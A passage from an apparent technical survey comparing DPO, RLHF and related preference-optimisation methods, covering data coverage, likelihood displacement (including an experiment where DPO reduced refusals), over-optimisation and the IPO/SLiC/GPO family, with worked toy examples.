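Shi and colleagues also analyse a method that needs less computation and penalises the size of the weights. Its guarantee is of order √(k log d / n), or about 0.019 with the same numbers, which is worse than DPO's 0.001. It is worse wherever the lower limit on DPO's error holds, because that limit requires n of about d² or more, and in that range √(k log d / n) is always larger than d/n. The method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that it beats DPO. The theorem also covers only two tokens, and Shi and colleagues say it doesn't directly extend to three.

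The gap disappears in a simpler model where the features describe whole responses instead of tokens. The reward and the optimal policy then depend on the same d weights, and both methods need the same amount of data.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had compared the two methods in a whole-response model with separate features for each network. The reward is a weighted sum of d_R features, and a policy's log-probabilities are weighted sums of d_P features, before normalisation. They measured how much true reward each method loses compared with the best policy, without subtracting a KL penalty. If both classes are realizable, the loss from limited data is of order

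√(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and both networks have 100 features. The RLHF formula gives a loss of 0.1, and the DPO formula gives 0.01 at β = 1, 0.1 at β = 0.1 and 1 at β = 0.01. But both methods also lose reward in proportion to β by staying close to the reference model. Nika and colleagues suggest setting β to about √(d_P/n) for DPO, which brings its loss to √(d_P/n). Which method loses less then depends on the number of features. If the policy needs 400 features and the reward model still needs 100, DPO loses 0.2 and RLHF 0.1.

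Nika and colleagues also considered rewards that no weighted sum of the features can express. RLHF then has an additional error that doesn't shrink with more data. DPO's additional error is multiplied by β, so they conclude that lowering β as the data grow can control it. This fails in the example with D, E and F, where the restricted DPO policy stays at the reference model for every β and so keeps writing F a third of the time.

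### The GPT-2 experiments

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2-large, with three random seeds per experiment. They finetuned the model on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and treated an existing harmlessness reward model as the true reward. They froze the first half of the network's blocks to get a weak policy. They used the true reward as the strong reward model, and trained only the last block and a new output layer to get a weak one.

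DPO did better than RLHF when the reward model was weak, whether the policy was strong or weak. Shi and colleagues attribute the result with two weak models to the reward model being less capable than the policy. RLHF did better when the policy was weak and the reward model was strong. When both were strong, the optima are the same in theory, but RLHF gained a clear advantage as the team scaled the rewards up from 0.4 to 4. They attribute this to online DPO's loss becoming a worse approximation to the RLHF objective when rewards are large.

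These results fit the theory, but they test it only loosely. The runs used online DPO, so they provide little evidence about the offline method. Freezing layers makes a network less capable, but nobody knows whether the full network can represent π*, so "strong" and "weak" are only proxies for realizable and misspecified. The strong reward condition also gives RLHF a perfect reward model, which nobody has outside experiments like these.

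A separate experiment compared offline DPO's implicit reward with an ordinary reward model, both trained from the same starting model on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. The labels marked which response was better overall in one version and which was safer in the other. All the models fitted at least 85% of their training pairs. The ordinary reward model did better than the implicit reward as the number of pairs fell. It had no special method for picking out a few features, so the result supports the general claim that rewards are easier to learn than policies more than it supports the theorem about k and d.

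Shi and colleagues also cite larger studies, including the film review experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They say DPO beat PPO in that experiment because PPO had a weak reward model. This can't be the whole explanation, since DPO also beat PPO when PPO had access to the true reward.

### Does the optimum have to rank the chosen response higher?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a much stricter condition. According to their main theorem, the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF optimum makes the chosen response more probable than the rejected one, for every pair in the dataset. From the formula for π*,

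log(π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x)) = log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β.

The condition is that the left side is positive. It fails if the reference model favours the rejected response too strongly for the reward gap to offset.

It fails in the A, B, C example. C has a reward of 2 and B has 1, so most judges choose C over B. But the reference model makes B three times as likely as C, so the log-odds of C over B at the RLHF optimum are log(1/3) + 1 = −0.10. The optimum gives B 38% and C 34%. If Yang and colleagues are right, DPO should end at a different model.

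With Bradley-Terry labels, the DPO loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward between each pair of responses matches the true reward gap, and this gives the same policy as RLHF. Under that policy, the response more likely to be preferred has a higher implicit reward, but not necessarily a higher probability.

The error is in the half of the proof meant to show that the condition is necessary. Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF optimum, make the chosen response slightly more probable relative to the rejected one, and calculate that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the labels in which the chosen response wins. Suppose C's margin over B rises from 1 to 1.2. On the 73% of comparisons that C wins, the loss falls from 0.313 to 0.263. On the 27% that B wins, it rises from 1.313 to 1.463. The average loss therefore rises from 0.582 to 0.586, so the RLHF optimum has the lower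 DPO loss.

The calculation also never uses the assumption that the condition fails, so the same steps would imply that DPO moves away from the RLHF optimum on the pair of C and A, where the condition holds. That conclusion contradicts the other half of the theorem, whose proof does use the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

In a note before the proofs, Yang and colleagues accept that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the optimum ranks higher. They argue that the methods still end at different models, because they take DPO's optimum to be an infinitely large margin. The margin does grow towards infinity if every pair has a single label and the policy can fit them all, which is a realistic worry because many datasets label each pair only once. But this happens whether or not their condition holds. An unrestricted reward model trained on the same labels would also push its reward gaps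 towards infinity, so an infinite margin doesn't separate DPO from RLHF.

Yang and colleagues show that a policy can improve its DPO loss while still giving the rejected response more probability than the chosen one. They call the set of such policies the "undesirable solution space". In the A, B, C example, the RLHF optimum belongs to this set, so their finding is a property of the objective that DPO and RLHF share. Making the chosen response the more probable one requires a different objective or a better reference model.

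The situation seems common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of the pairs in a version of the UltraFeedback dataset violate their condition. The reference model's log-probability gaps between the two responses have a standard deviation of 46.69, while the reward gap divided by β averages only 0.20. Large log-probability gaps are expected for whole responses, since longer ones usually have lower total probability. But the reward gaps are suspiciously small. They average 0.02 before dividing by β, and a chosen response with that advantage would win only 50.5% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. With rewards on a more realistic scale, fewer pairs would violate the condition, though probably still many.

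To change the outcome, Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization. It adds a third term to the RLHF objective, which rewards the policy for making chosen responses more probable than rejected ones. After some approximation, this leads to the DPO loss with an extra margin:

−log σ(βh − γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x))).

The constant γ sets the strength of the new term, and γ = 0 gives DPO. A positive γ makes the required gap larger than it would be from the labels alone, especially for responses with low probability under the reference model. Taken literally, the formula is unusable for long responses. With γ = 0.25, the value in the main experiments, two 100-token responses would need a margin of about 6 × 10²⁹ if every token had probability one half. The experiments presumably used rescaled probabilities.

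On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Constrained Preference Optimization won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, while DPO won 28.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of user instructions, the length-controlled win rates were 26.6% for Constrained Preference Optimization and 25.1% for DPO.

The gap was much larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference model. They finetuned it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset and used the rest for preference finetuning. DPO's length-controlled win rates were between 15% and 17%, and those of Constrained Preference Optimization were between 24% and 28%. The extra margin seems to help when the reference model is bad, which is a reason to prefer a different objective in that situation. This result is compatible with DPO and RLHF sharing the original objective.

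## What happens to responses that the preference pairs do not cover?

In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose that judges compare only A and B. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when B's log-ratio exceeds A's by 1, their true reward gap. The reference model makes A twice as likely as B, so the trained policy has to make B 1.36 times as likely as A. The loss requires nothing else. C can have any probability, and A and B share the rest:

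| A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 52% | 10% | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 28% | 38% | 34% | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 4% | 6% | 90% | 0.58 | 1.77 |

The middle row is the RLHF optimum for the true rewards, but the DPO loss does not favour it over the others. The network, its starting point and the optimiser determine which policy training reaches.

RLHF has no comparisons with C either, so its reward model must extrapolate C's score. But RLHF samples from the policy, and whenever the policy generates C, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies. If the reward model scores C the same as A, the RLHF optimum gives C a probability of 7%. The policy in the last row is optimal only if the reward model scores C 4.85 points above A, when the true gap is 2. RLHF can therefore go wrong on C too, but only a large overestimate of C's score would produce that policy.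 DPO can produce it without any error on A and B.

### How much coverage does each method need?

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about this difference in *The Importance of Online Data*. They assume that the reference model generated the responses in the dataset and measure coverage by the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). A large ratio means that the policy produces a response much more often than it appears in the data.

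Global coverage means that this ratio is at most some constant G for every policy, prompt and response. This is the same as requiring the reference model to give every response a probability of at least 1/G. If the reference model writes all the data in the example, G is 10, because a policy could always answer C, which the reference model writes 10% of the time. Partial coverage is weaker and limits the ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

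DPO needs global coverage. Song and colleagues prove that without it, a policy's implicit rewards can match the true rewards almost perfectly on the data while the policy scores minus infinity on the RLHF objective. Their proof uses two responses that the reference model can generate and a third to which it assigns zero probability. Suppose β = 1 and the policy's implicit rewards for the first two are both too low by 0.1. The DPO loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards, which is still correct. But the probabilities of these two responses now add up to only 90.5%, and the other 9.5% goes to the third response, which makes the KL penalty infinite. A real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the penalty would be large but finite.

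With global coverage, DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most of order G√ε, where G is the global coverage constant and ε is the mean squared error of DPO's implicit reward on the reference model's responses. RLHF has a similar guarantee, but with the partial coverage constant, which is never larger than G and can be much smaller. The proof for RLHF assumes that the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. The RLHF policy then can't move further than a KL divergence of 2R/β from the reference model, so coverage beyond that distance doesn't matter.

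Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail on the same example as DPO if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. They consider this unrealistic because practitioners routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas nothing comparable limits the implicit reward in DPO.

Both constants are large for a real language model. If the reference model gives every token of a 100-token response probability one half, G is at least 10³⁰. The constant for partial coverage is also huge, because a policy can raise the probability of that response to 1% at a KL divergence of only 0.64, which makes the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's about 10²⁸. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a small KL divergence allows enormous ratios. The theorem explains why RLHF might do better on narrow data, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how much better.

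*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a later survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), states the theorem too strongly. It defines partial coverage as coverage of the optimal policy alone and says that this is enough for online RL. Song and colleagues assume coverage of all policies near the reference model in their proof, and conjecture that covering only the optimal one would not be enough. The survey also attributes the advantage of online methods to exploration, but in the theorem the reward model learns only from the old pairs, and the fresh samples help by limiting the KL divergence.

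Song and colleagues use this idea in their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It minimises the DPO loss on the preference pairs plus λ KL(π ‖ π_ref), and estimates the KL term from responses that the current policy generates. These responses need no labels or scores, so HyPO needs no reward model or critic. However, unlike DPO, it has to generate text during training.

They compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge and three random seeds:

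| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The fall in KL divergence is far larger than the variation between seeds. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviation is about 2.5 points for each method. Song and colleagues also finetuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO barely changed it, at 8.09.

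HyPO's summaries still won less often than PPO's did in earlier work with a similar set-up. If the missing KL penalty were DPO's only problem, HyPO should have matched PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better, which fits the evidence that rewards are easier to learn than policies.

### Can DPO reach its minimum without writing the chosen responses?

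When each pair has only one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) examines which policies then have the lowest loss. Suppose the dataset contains only one comparison, in which B beat A, and β = 1. A policy that writes B 99% of the time and A 1% has a margin of 5.3 and a loss of 0.005. Another policy writes C, which is not in the dataset, 99% of the time, B 1%, and A only once in a trillion responses. Its margin is 23.7 and its loss is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The second policy fits the label better, even though it writes the winning response only 1% of the time.

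Fisch and colleagues prove that when each response appears in only one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response, a policy approaches the minimum DPO loss if the rejected responses' total probability goes to zero while every chosen response keeps some probability, however small. The policy can put all the remaining probability on responses outside the dataset. Changing β affects how fast training approaches the minimum but not which policies are optimal.

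Real networks share parameters between responses, which can make the outcome better or worse. Fisch and colleagues also study a simple language model in which a response's probability depends only on how often each word appears, not on word order. Suppose it has a vocabulary of five words and trains on "the plan is good" (chosen) and "the plan is bad" (rejected). The first three words appear in both responses and cancel, so DPO only raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad". If all five words start equally likely, moving each of those two scores by 3 lowers the chosen response's probability from 0.16% to 0.007% and raises that of "good good good good" from 0.16% to 57%. The more words two responses share, the less of the chosen response DPO reinforces.

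### Is it bad if the chosen response loses probability?

Several groups noticed that DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the drop in the chosen response's probability. The paper describes the displacement as harmless when the probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones.

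Displacement can be an improvement. Suppose the policy's log-ratios depend on a single feature, such as politeness, and A, B and C have values of 0, 1 and 2. Comparisons of A and B then also determine the log-ratio of C, so DPO finds the RLHF optimum without any comparisons that include C. At β = 0.5, this optimum gives A 7%, B 27% and C 66%. B falls from 30% to 27%, even though it won most of its comparisons, because the fitted log-ratios correctly rank C above it.

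Song and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features. They trained on 10,000 pairs drawn from 50 of the responses. Both DPO and online RL made the preferred responses less likely and the best response, which was not in the data, more likely. In a second simulation, the responses shared no features, so the data contained no information about the unseen ones. DPO still made the unseen responses more likely on average, although they could be arbitrarily bad.

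Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, repeat an earlier argument that some decline in the probability of the chosen responses is expected. In many recipes, SFT first trains the reference model on the chosen responses. If these responses then resemble the reference model's own samples, their average log-ratio is about −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which starts at zero and must fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. Song and colleagues object that the reference model more plausibly wrote both responses in each pair, not just the chosen ones. The argument therefore depends on the recipe, and even where it holds, it doesn't show where the lost probability goes.

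### Where does the probability go?

Razin and colleagues finetuned three models on the preferred answers to prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 21 percentage points in every setting, so displacement doesn't require long responses or conflicting examples.

When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%. This was harmless because the probability went to other spellings of "yes", such as one with a leading space.

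Training on a preference pair can raise the score of a token that appears in neither response. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and its score is the inner product of the two. When the chosen and rejected responses are single tokens, training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Whatever the two token vectors have in common cancels out, and the difference may point towards a third token's vector, which raises that token's score.

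Suppose the first coordinate stands for how negative a word is. "No" has the vector (1, 1), "Never" has (2, 0) and "Yes" has (−1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), and one step in that direction has these effects:

| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 80% | 51.5% |
| Never | −2 | 10% | 0.9% |
| Yes | +2 | 10% | 47.6% |

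The step reduces the DPO loss by making "No" 59 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times. But "Never" is the more negative of the two words, so moving away from it also moves the model towards "Yes".

In longer responses, the hidden vectors at each position matter as well. If the model represents the chosen and the rejected response in similar ways, pushing down the rejected one also pushes down the chosen one. Razin and colleagues measure this with a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Writing H_w and H_l for the sums of the hidden vectors along the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

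H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w.

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. The score's derivation assumes that training can change each hidden vector freely, and it replaces a set of varying coefficients with 1, so Razin and colleagues tested the score. They ranked the pairs in two preference datasets by CHES, picked groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the groups with higher scores always had larger drops in the chosen responses' log-probability. At the low end of the ranking, the chosen responses gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

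### How training a model to refuse made it refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement can undo safety training. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to every prompt. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. If only one of the two was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model's scores determined the preference. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

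On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Training included no competing helpfulness objective, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

Both models already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both the chosen and rejected responses were refusals. Such pairs resemble "No" against "Never" and had high CHES scores after correcting for length. Training only on pairs of two refusals reduced refusals, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

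The models had written these responses themselves, so using responses from the initial policy is not enough to prevent displacement. The experiment is close to a worst case, with small models, a single narrow task and mostly near-identical pairs. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

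### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to drop the pairs that cause the problem. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but when they kept more than that, refusals dropped again. Discarding at least 85% of the data is expensive if people labelled it. A set of more varied responses, written by many models and labelled by people, caused no displacement even without filtering, so collecting more distinct pairs may be the better option.

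Other methods change the loss. One adds an SFT term, which rewards the policy for keeping the chosen responses likely. DPOP (Pal et al., 2024) is a variant that penalizes the policy when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. In the refusal experiment, an ordinary SFT term prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusals more.

Fisch and colleagues instead add the penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π), which reverses the order of the two models in RLHF's penalty. This penalty averages over the reference model's responses, so it can be estimated from samples generated before training. It grows when the policy stops generating responses that the reference model generates.

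The example with comparisons of only A and B shows how these terms differ. If an added term has a very small weight, it merely picks one of the policies that minimise the DPO loss:

| Added term | Responses it needs | C's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | none | anything |
| SFT on the chosen responses | the preference pairs | 0% |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | samples from the reference model | 10% |
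| KL(π ‖ π_ref), as in HyPO | samples from the current policy | 11% |

All three terms rule out the policy that writes C 90% of the time. But none reaches the 34% that C should get, because the data contain no information about C's reward. The SFT term is the most restrictive. It removes C altogether, which would be the best of the three outcomes if C were harmful.

Fisch and colleagues also reintroduce a separate reward model, but without reinforcement learning. Their distillation method uses a squared-error loss to train the policy so that βh, its implicit reward gap on each pair, matches the gap between the reward model's scores. The target is always finite, so margins can't grow without limit. However, the proof that this leads to the RLHF optimum requires training pairs that cover every possible response, so distillation alone doesn't solve the coverage problem. Fisch and colleagues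 tested their methods on summarisation data in which they varied how often the longer summary won. Distillation did better than DPO on biased data, especially when combined with the added KL term, and the results were similar on unbiased data.

A third group of methods replaces the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with another measure of how far the policy has moved. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) introduced f-DPO, which works for a family of such measures called f-divergences. Each has a function f, and the loss for a pair becomes

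−log σ(β f′(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β f′(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

For the usual KL penalty, f′ is the logarithm plus a constant, and the constant cancels, leaving DPO. (The formula printed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) omits the logistic function and β.) In the experiments in *Beyond Reverse KL*, the usual penalty generally gave the best alignment but less varied outputs, and other divergences could trade some alignment for more variety. Changing f doesn't make the loss depend on responses outside the pairs, so C's share in the example remains undetermined.

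χPO, from Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, aims directly at poor coverage. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak when the reward estimates are unreliable, because it lets the policy multiply a response's probability by an exponential function of its reward. χPO combines the KL penalty with the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio. In the loss, this replaces log z with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref. With β = 1, an implicit reward of 10 makes a response about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model in DPO, but only 7.9 times as likely in χPO.

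χPO's loss alone doesn't determine C's share either. A policy with 4.5% on A, 5.5% on B and 90% on C fits the comparisons of A and B exactly. But in χPO this policy implies that C is 13.7 points better than A, compared with 4.85 in DPO. Huang and colleagues assume that true rewards lie in a limited range, and such a limit rules out extreme policies much sooner under χPO.

χPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover the policy it is meant to match. Coverage is measured by the average of π/π_ref over that policy's responses. If the reference model writes all the data in the example, this average is 1.8 for the RLHF optimum and 10 for the policy that always answers C. The amount of data χPO needs grows with the first number, while methods without such protection need enough data for the worst policy in the class. χPO should therefore do nearly as well as any policy the data cover well,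 and never much worse than the reference model.

Huang and colleagues also prove that adding an SFT term on the reference model's responses, which amounts to the KL(π_ref ‖ π) penalty, doesn't give this guarantee in general. Earlier proofs that it did relied on a convex policy class, in which averaging the probabilities of any two policies gives another policy in the class, but neural networks don't have this property.

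A more recent remedy changes the pairs instead of the loss. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose POET, which cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. They reason that early tokens largely determine a response's quality, while DPO gives every token the same weight. In their tests, the better response stayed better after cutting in 91% to 99% of pairs. POET may also reduce displacement, since Razin and colleagues found that pairs with high CHES scores often have a longer rejected response.

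POET raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.9% to 28.4% with a base version of Llama-3-8B. The benefit was less clear for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but its ordinary win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 36.3% to 29.1%.

### Does more training make the policy worse?

In RLHF, a policy that keeps raising its reward model's score eventually gets worse by the standard the reward model was meant to capture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this over-optimisation using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but that does not necessarily make it immune.

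Rafailov and colleagues found that it is not. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two other DPO-style methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each method and size. They tested the models after one pass through the data and at four earlier checkpoints, using GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

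Win rates rose as the policy's KL divergence from the reference model increased, then fell. With small values of β, which allow the most movement, the 6.9-billion-parameter models mostly performed best after a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest models moved furthest from the reference model and began to decline almost immediately. IPO kept the KL divergence lower than DPO and SLiC did, and at the largest size it showed little or no over-optimisation.

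The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF also fits these results. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, it has the form

win rate ≈ d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. It had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d did about as well, so the experiments support the hump more firmly than the exact formula. They also rely on GPT-4's judgement as the measure of true quality.

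DPO-trained models can over-optimise by writing ever longer responses. Rafailov and colleagues tested a version of the loss that corrects for length, but quality still rose and then fell with further optimisation. They attribute this to the many policies that minimise the loss equally well, some of which put most of their probability on responses outside the data. In a toy problem with a small recurrent network and a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair, while both sequences in the pair became less likely.

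The usual training statistics don't show when win rate has passed its peak. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between win rate and either the training loss or how accurately the implicit reward ranked preference pairs. Finding the best checkpoint requires sampling responses from the policy and judging them, even if training is entirely offline.

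## How do the other losses on preference pairs differ from DPO?

IPO and SLiC use the same log-ratio margin h as DPO but apply a different loss function to it. SimPO, CPO and ORPO drop the reference model, so their losses do not contain h. All of these methods can train offline on the same preference pairs as DPO, but they differ in how much of DPO's link to RLHF they keep.

### Replacing rewards with win probabilities

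Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from the probability that a judge prefers one response to another, without assuming that rewards lie behind it. Their ΨPO objective (Ψ is the Greek letter psi) is to maximise

E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ from μ.

Here μ is the behaviour policy, the model that generated the responses in the preference data. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, and τ weights the KL penalty, as β does in RLHF.

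Under the Bradley-Terry model, the objective matches RLHF's up to a constant when Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of winning. Ψ(P(y beats y′)) then equals r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant. The objective therefore has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) uses Ψ(q) = q instead. The policy then maximises its average probability of beating a response from μ, minus the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model also generated the data in the example where responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2. A, B and C then beat a response sampled from it 39%, 62% and 80% of the time. With τ = 1, the IPO optimum gives them probabilities of 53%, 33% and 13%, while RLHF with β = 1 gives them 28%, 38% and 34%. IPO stays closer to the reference model because win probabilities can't differ by more than 1, whereas rewards can differ by any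 amount. At τ = 0.2, IPO gives 26%, 40% and 33%, almost the same as RLHF with β = 1, so the same coefficient imposes a much stronger penalty in IPO.

The log-odds also rise steeply as a win probability nears 100%, so raising it from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this undesirable, and it becomes a serious problem when labels are unanimous.

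### What happens when every label agrees?

Suppose a prompt has two responses, each with probability 1/2 under both the reference model and μ, and β = τ = 1. If one response beats the other with probability p, DPO's optimal margin is log(p/(1 − p)). IPO's optimal margin is the difference between the two responses' average win probabilities against responses drawn from μ, which is (2p − 1)/2.

| Win probability p | DPO margin | Winner's share, DPO | IPO margin | Winner's share, IPO |
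|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 0.10 | 52% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 0.30 | 57% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99% | 0.49 | 62% |
| 100% | infinite | 100% | 0.50 | 62% |

In the last row, a larger β doesn't limit DPO's margin, because an infinite reward gap divided by β is still infinite. IPO's margin is 1/(2τ), so τ still limits it. The winner gets 51% at τ = 10 and 99% at τ = 0.1.

Judges rarely agree completely, but small datasets often make it look as if they do. If 80% of judges would choose a response, three independent judges all choose it about half the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous. This apparent unanimity is a problem for the exact RLHF optimum as well as for DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF copes better in practice because reward models underfit. Training and regularisation keep their scores finite, so the KL penalty can still hold the policy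 near the reference model. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

They tested this on toy problems with three possible responses and one label per pair. When the labels put the responses in a consistent order, DPO learned to always choose the top one, for every τ they tried. IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when τ was large. They also report that DPO eliminates a response that never won. This follows from the loss, but the dataset they print for this test can't show it, because it has one win each for two responses and no comparison with the third.

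Another of their toy results is harder to explain. Among four responses, the fourth beat each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beat the second 99% of the time and lost to each of the other two 75% of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO preferred the fourth response and DPO the first. But if every pair is equally common, DPO's exact optimum also favours the fourth. DPO's loss is lowest when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. With a uniform reference policy, that optimum ranks responses by average win rate. DPO's preference for the first response must therefore come from how they sampled or optimised.

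### How IPO learns from single labels

By the usual formula for the optimal policy, IPO's margin between y and y′ should be the difference in their average win probabilities, divided by τ. Nobody knows these probabilities, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that individual labels are enough. Their loss gives the margin a target of 1/τ if y won and 0 if it lost, and counts each pair in both orders. For one pair this adds up to (h − 1/τ)² + h², which has its minimum at h = 1/(2τ). The IPO loss is therefore

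(h − 1/(2τ))².

With τ = 0.1, the target margin between the chosen and rejected responses is 5 for every pair. If judges disagree about a pair, some labels set the target at 5 and others at −5, so the best margin is somewhere in between.

The proof assumes that both responses in a pair are independent draws from μ. A unique optimum also requires that μ covers every response the reference model can write. If judges compare only A and B, IPO fixes their margin but, like DPO, leaves C's share of the probability undetermined.

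*Cal-DPO* (2024) lists independence from the Bradley-Terry model as a possible advantage of IPO and SLiC. This is right in the sense that IPO's optimum has a clear meaning for any kind of judge, as the policy with the highest average win probability for its KL divergence. But DPO doesn't need Bradley-Terry judges to match RLHF either, as the proof for matching classes showed, provided that the best-fitting rewards are finite. When the judges don't follow Bradley-Terry, ΨPO with the log-odds may have a different optimum from both DPO and RLHF.

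### DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family

A reward model is a classifier that predicts which of two responses won. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, use this to put the three methods into one family, GPO. Take any loss f from the literature on classification, and replace the reward gap with βh:

- DPO uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−βh)).
- IPO uses the squared loss, (βh − 1)², where β equals 2τ in the notation above.
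- SLiC uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βh), which is zero once βh reaches 1.

SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) looked different in its original form for human feedback, which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues published in 2023. It compared log-probabilities without a reference model and added an SFT term:

max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_w|x).

According to the gradients in *3D-Properties* (2024), once the chosen response leads the rejected one by δ, the comparison term has no effect and only the SFT term trains the policy. The GPO version omits the SFT term.

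Tang and colleagues also generalise the proof that links DPO to RLHF. The policy that minimises f(βh) is the RLHF optimum for a reward model trained with the same f, so the link doesn't depend on DPO's logistic loss. As with DPO, this requires exact optimisation and matching classes. The reward depends on the loss. With the squared loss, it's the average win probability, up to scale and a constant. With the hinge loss and two responses, the best reward gap is 1 whether the favoured response wins 60% or 99% of the time, so SLiC discards information about how strong the preference is. At 100%, any gap of at least 1 is equally good.

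The table shows how strongly each loss's gradient pushes up a pair's margin during training, scaled so that each starts at 1. DPO uses β = 1. IPO and SLiC use β = 0.5, which puts both IPO's target and SLiC's cut-off at a margin of 2.

| Margin h | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
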